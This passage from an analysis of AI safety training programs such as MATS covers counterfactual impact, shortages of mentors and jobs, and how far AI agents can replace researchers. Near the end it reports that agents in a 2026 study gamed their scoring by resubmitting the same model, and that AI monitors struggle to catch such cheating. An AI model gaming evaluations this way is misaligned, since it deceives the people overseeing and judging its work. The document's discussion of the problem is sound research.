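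In MATS's own career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by about eight to one, so if 75 percent work on safety, about 9 percent work on capabilities. Among some 650 alumni of nine fellowships, about 30, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams in mid-2025. That count relied on quick judgments from public profiles, and a job title doesn't always show what someone works on.

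With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the average capabilities researcher would have to do eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good to cancel the benefit. Many more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one more capabilities researcher probably makes less difference than one more safety researcher. Skeptics reply that some alignment research also makes AI systems more useful and brings dangerous ones closer, so counting job titles understates the harm.

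The ratio also doesn't account for what participants would have done without the fellowship. Training the 9 percent did little harm if most of them would have gone into capabilities work anyway, and the fellowship did less good if many of the 75 percent would have worked on safety anyway.

### Would they have entered the field anyway?

None of the main alignment fellowships has published a comparison between its fellows and the applicants it narrowly rejected. ARENA's staff have looked at people near their admission cutoff but haven't published the results. They believe that attending made a difference, but accept that this could be because the ARENA name impresses employers.

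The cost of an additional researcher depends almost entirely on this missing number. The table below assumes that 75 percent of fellows end up in the field. It uses the autumn 2026 terms for the main program and an average of $124,000 per fellow when the extension is included.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Main program only | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $600,000 | $2.5 million |
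| 50% | $120,000 | $500,000 |
| 25% | $60,000 | $250,000 |

All these figures exclude housing and staff costs, and the extension also pays for up to a year of research, which is valuable in itself. Even so, MATS could be either one of the cheapest or one of the most expensive ways to add a researcher.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried to get around this problem in 2023 by modeling its own training programs. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which give more weight to more capable researchers and more relevant topics, and less to later research. It also estimated how likely participants were to become researchers with and without each program. Those estimates were largely its own judgments, so the models are useful for seeing which assumptions matter but can't show whether a program works.

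MATS aims mainly to speed up the careers of people who are likely to become researchers eventually, so Kidd thinks it is a mistake to focus on whether fellows would have entered the field anyway. Without MATS, he argues, they would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If a fellowship costing $30,000 gets someone into research six months sooner, the funder pays $60,000 for each year of research gained, not counting the researcher's salary. That would be good value, provided nobody equally good would have taken the job in the meantime.

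This defense is sensible, and MATS could test it by comparing how long fellows and rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field. A lottery among good applicants would be the most reliable test. Kidd questions what MATS would gain from randomizing and expects results to take 6 to 18 months. He also believes that very powerful AI is near, in which case a weaker cohort would be a real loss. Mentors who volunteer their time might also not accept fellows chosen by chance.

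MATS could run a cheaper test by comparing fellows with people on its waiting list. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 63 people highly enough for the waiting list but not for an offer. MATS could check in a few years how many of them work in the field, leaving out anyone who later got a place. If 75 percent of the 126 fellows do, MATS could reliably detect a difference from a single cohort only if the share from the waiting list were about 55 percent or lower. By pooling three cohorts of the same size, it could detect a gap of about 12 points.

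Waitlisted applicants are still slightly weaker than those with offers, so a gap between the two groups' outcomes would probably overstate MATS's effect. But some waitlisted applicants will join other fellowships, which would make MATS look less useful than it is. A small gap would then mean that MATS is not much better than its competitors, even if fellowships as a whole bring many people into the field.

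### Applicants, mentors or jobs?

MATS describes AI risk as a "talent-constrained" problem, but it rejected 94 percent of its applicants in summer 2026. Both can be true if the field lacks particular kinds of people. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, finds enough young technical researchers but too few people to supervise them. Research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

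MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, or about 1.2 per mentor. Mentors choose from the applicants who pass the scoring. If mentors are the limit, attracting another thousand applicants would make the fellows somewhat better without adding any places. Another 50 mentors would add about 60 places, which the current waiting list could fill.

Hiring managers and others whom MATS interviewed said that a shortage of supervisors leaves promising juniors without jobs after fellowships, even where there is money to pay them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so organizations that can't spare anyone to train recruits hire people who need almost no supervision. Some larger organizations had room for more people but couldn't get approval to hire them.

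These were impressions from 23 interviews at organizations that MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in how people see the field's needs. Żurek acknowledges that her review draws heavily on MATS and on Kidd, so it isn't fully independent evidence. She also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that some programs lack applicants who meet their standards. But she thinks even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Mentors probably turn away some people who are as good as those they accept.

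Research managers might help more than additional mentors. They need to understand the research and manage people well, but they don't need to be outstanding researchers. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours wrote after talking to Kidd, describes research management as a substantial bottleneck. If managers took over enough work to halve the time each fellow needs from a mentor, the same 100 mentors could supervise 240 people.

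A program could also pay for mentors' time. A fee of $12,000 for each fellow would add less than a fifth to the maximum stipend and computing budget of a technical fellow in winter 2027. The fee might not attract a mentor who already earns $500,000 a year, but it might persuade a university or a small nonprofit to let its staff mentor more people.

### Can the field employ them?

The number of jobs depends on the size of the field, which nobody has measured well. Kidd estimates that it has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, cites a 2025 count of 1,100, of whom 600 did technical work, and annual growth of 21 to 30 percent since 2020. The two figures probably differ so much because they include different people, especially at AI companies.

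Some fellows attend more than one program. If a fifth of the 2026 graduates are repeats, about 1,800 different people will finish, and if a quarter of them want work outside the field, 1,350 will be looking for a job in it. Suppose the field grows by 30 percent a year and another 5 percent of its posts fall vacant. That would create 1,400 openings if the field has 4,000 posts, just enough for everyone, but only 385 if it has 1,100, or more than three candidates for each opening.

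The second case is probably closer to the truth, because fellows also compete for those jobs with experienced people, whom employers prefer. But some SPAR mentees and other students won't need a job for a year or two. The estimates suggest that the field now trains more junior researchers than it can employ, but they are too rough to show how many more.

Alumni who start organizations could change this. If 10 percent of 446 fellows helped found organizations, with two founders and ten other employees at each, they would have created about 220 jobs besides the founders' own. A fellowship would then add jobs as well as people to fill them, which ordinary training grants seldom do. However, the numbers of founders and employees per organization are guesses, and some of the money for those jobs would probably have paid for other research.

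Kidd thinks a shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits the field's growth. Field-builders recruit people and run programs like his own. Żurek agrees about field-builders and grantmakers but found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She also reports that generalist jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable, because most training is for researchers. MATS started a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and Kairos has begun a generalist residency with Constellation, a research center in Berkeley.

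### Is there enough money?

The Alignment Project had more promising applications than it could fund, which suggests a shortage of money. Grantmakers also pass up promising projects because they don't have time to assess them. Żurek reports that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and that they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 of them gave away $300 million, each would be responsible for almost $7 million.

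Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money, according to Żurek, and it excludes some categories of project entirely. Researchers in those categories can be short of money while the field as a whole isn't. A government grant program could help them most by funding what Coefficient Giving won't, though it would have to draw its reviewers from the same small pool of experts.

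MATS is also trying to recruit more senior people. In August 2026, it opened applications for a Residency that will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. One of its three tracks is for professors and industry researchers from adjacent fields who have no record in AI safety. Thirty people is few compared with the 2,000 or more who will finish fellowships in 2026, but if a third of them went on to supervise three juniors each, every yearly cohort would add places for 30 juniors.

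## Does the argument hold if AI systems do part of the research?

Romer's case for subsidizing supply assumes that only people can do research. But AI companies now use AI systems for part of their research, and a laboratory can rent more of those systems without waiting for anyone to finish a doctorate. Romer could disregard equipment because it made up so little of universities' research spending, but it matters more when it includes AI systems that do part of the research.

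### How much research can compute buy?

Project money can buy more research without more people only if compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, can replace researchers. Economists measure how easily it can with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which laboratories raise their compute per researcher when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory that can't find researchers can make up for it with more compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much research the laboratory can do.

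Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI systems can do a share α. Let *L* be the number of researchers and *X* the amount of compute, counted as the number of researchers it could replace on the tasks AI can do. Once there is enough compute for people to leave all those tasks to AI, research output is

$$R = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{-\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{-\rho}\right]^{-1/\rho} \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

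*X* is divided by α because the compute is spread over AI's share of the tasks, and *L* is divided by 1 − α because the researchers are spread over the rest.

If σ is below 1, output can never exceed $L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, however much compute the laboratory adds, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. The table uses Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, and assumes a field of 100 researchers who would each produce one unit of research a year without AI.

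| Compute, in researchers replaced | Output if AI can do every task | Output if AI can do half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 428 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 546 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 591 |

In the row with compute worth 1,000 researchers, if AI can do every task, doubling the compute raises output by 91 percent and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 9 percent. If AI can do half the tasks, doubling the compute raises output by 11 percent and doubling the number of researchers raises it by 71 percent. So a government could need more researchers than before even though AI does most of the work.

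Pay would also respond differently. In the same row, one more researcher adds 3.5 units of research if AI can do half the tasks, compared with one unit without AI. Employers would offer researchers more, and even a grant that paid only for compute would raise salaries. If AI can do every task, no employer has a reason to pay a researcher more than it costs to run the AI that does the same work.

Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of automation across the whole economy, so the table illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it for any real field.

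### Estimates from before AI did much research

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Their estimates imply that a company in this field should spend 29 to 44 percent of its research budget on compute, whereas most American science spends less than 20 percent on equipment. They estimate that σ is very close to 1.

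Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.6, which would make the two strong substitutes. But the largest AI models also grew, so near-full-scale experiments became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero.

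They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its main models. The data can't settle which version is right. Both studies cover years when people did nearly all the thinking, so they mostly measure whether a laboratory can run more experiments instead of planning them more carefully. Tests of AI systems doing the research themselves are more relevant, and almost all date from 2026.

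### Agents with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it and submit the model for scoring.

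The score combined three to five public tests, and a method had to improve the model's results on all of them to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human ideas closed 20 percent.

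Unlike the people, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor". The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. A second experiment is more informative because it removed this advantage. They started 30 runs from the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The runs that began with human ideas did no better.

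An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, while the researchers earned 150 dollars an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about 960 dollars, not counting the chips for training, compared with 1,200 dollars for eight hours of one researcher's time. For this kind of work, compute already looks like a good substitute for researchers. Chen did the study as an Anthropic fellow, so a training program funded evidence that agents can do some of the work it trains people for.

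People still chose the ten failures and tests that measured them well. Most alignment questions have no such tests, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge.

### Agents without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on that harder kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI model credit and time on specialized chips to answer each question. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

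Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and spent less than half of their credit. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats when they should have tried a different approach.

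Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the results, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with an OpenAI model and saw similar failures, but newer models might do better. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will always have poor judgment.

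Studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the weakness persists. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a scientist rated 24 research proposals that agents had written on the subject of the scientist's own paper. Three quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) used 152 papers that another major conference had selected for oral presentation. Agents given comparable background often failed to reach the researchers' key decisions. The low ratings are the stronger evidence, because a decision that differs from the researchers' isn't necessarily worse.

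### What the companies say about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but outsiders can't check them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents succeeded 46 percent of the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents could monitor a training run unaided 79 percent of the time, but succeeded only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

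OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. Taken literally, this means six people with agents can do as much as ten without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. However, the question was hypothetical.

Most of the main ideas still came from people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The exception was researchers who worked on the early training of OpenAI's newest model, some of whom had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. Meanwhile, the time OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September,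 partly through hiring.

Anthropic's measure is broader. Campbell (2026) reported in September that, according to the company, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. In its own post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic puts the February figure at under 1 percent and says that its models did the rating. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, but published only the totals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the remaining 74 percent consists of tasks that AI will soon take over or of judgments that it still makes badly.

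### Training against the calendar

OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Rundown AI, a newsletter. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) expected it in 2047. That goal is harder than automating AI research, which could therefore happen well before then.

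The table rests on the crude assumption that human research ends on the forecast date, but it shows what is at stake for each kind of training.

| Training | Finishes | Working years before March 2028 | Working years before 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellowship from January 2027 | April 2027 | 0.9 | 20 |
| The same, with a one-year extension | April 2028 | 0 | 19 |
| Four-year doctorate from October 2027 | October 2031 | 0 | 15 |
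| Six-year doctorate from October 2027 | October 2033 | 0 | 13 |

If OpenAI meets its target, only short retraining that starts almost immediately adds researchers in time, although people on extensions and doctorates would do some research while they train. If the panels' forecasts are closer to the truth, a doctoral graduate has well over a decade to contribute, and even the nine years an education subsidy took to catch up in the Danish model would be an acceptable wait.

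A funder can weigh more than one date for when AI takes over the research. Suppose it gives 2028 a 30 percent chance and 2047 a 70 percent chance. The expected working years from a four-year doctorate fall from 15 to 10.5, and those from a three-month fellowship fall from 20 to about 14. Both lose roughly 30 percent, so the chance of the early date hardly changes which is the better buy. It favors the fellowship only if a year of work before 2028 is worth far more than a later one. That is plausible in alignment, where work done before AI takes over could affect whether anyone can trust it afterwards.

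Compute grants take effect immediately, regardless of when AI automates research. If automation comes in 2028, each dollar may buy more research then than it does now, so a funder might hold some money back. But waiting would be a mistake if the field first needs better tests and people who can judge the results. If automation is decades away, compute mostly makes existing researchers more productive, and compute grants should grow with the number of researchers. Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but quickly stops helping with harder ones.

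Tadepalli's estimates are less favorable to training people. In 80 percent of his simulations, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks so fast that AI's efficiency in using compute becomes the tighter limit. But he assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Some short tasks may still be too hard for AI, such as seeing that a project is hopeless, which may take an experienced scientist only five minutes but which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do in six days.

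### Choosing problems and checking results

The skills most likely to stay scarce are the ones agents lacked in these tests: picking a question worth answering, deciding what evidence would settle it and knowing when to start over. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role early in a project, when researchers choose ideas. It also found that agents were not good enough at locating where other agents had cheated.

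Checking matters especially in alignment because an error can make a dangerous system look safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, warns that agents could produce convincing research with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They relied on AI monitors because a person would need 40 working weeks to spend an hour on each attempt.

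Present programs teach these skills unevenly. ARENA's courses concentrate on the technical work that agents are improving at fastest, though someone who can't write an experiment will struggle to spot a flaw in one. The 12 weeks at MATS leave fellows little time to pursue a bad idea, notice the problem and recover. Anthropic's mentors choose most of their fellows' topics. A doctorate is the slowest training, but it gives students years to learn from their mistakes, so it may be the best preparation for working with AI if they finish in time.

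AI agents could also reduce the training that project grants provide. A professor who can pay an AI company to run experiments would hire fewer graduate students, so the grant would produce fewer future researchers. Nobody has measured this yet, but if it happens, governments will need fellowships and training grants more than Romer thought, to train students whose labor laboratories no longer need.

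Programs could start teaching people to judge agents' work now. Kirgis and colleagues have published expert reviews alongside the agents' work on the personas paper. A fellowship could ask its participants to review that work and then compare their verdicts with the experts'.
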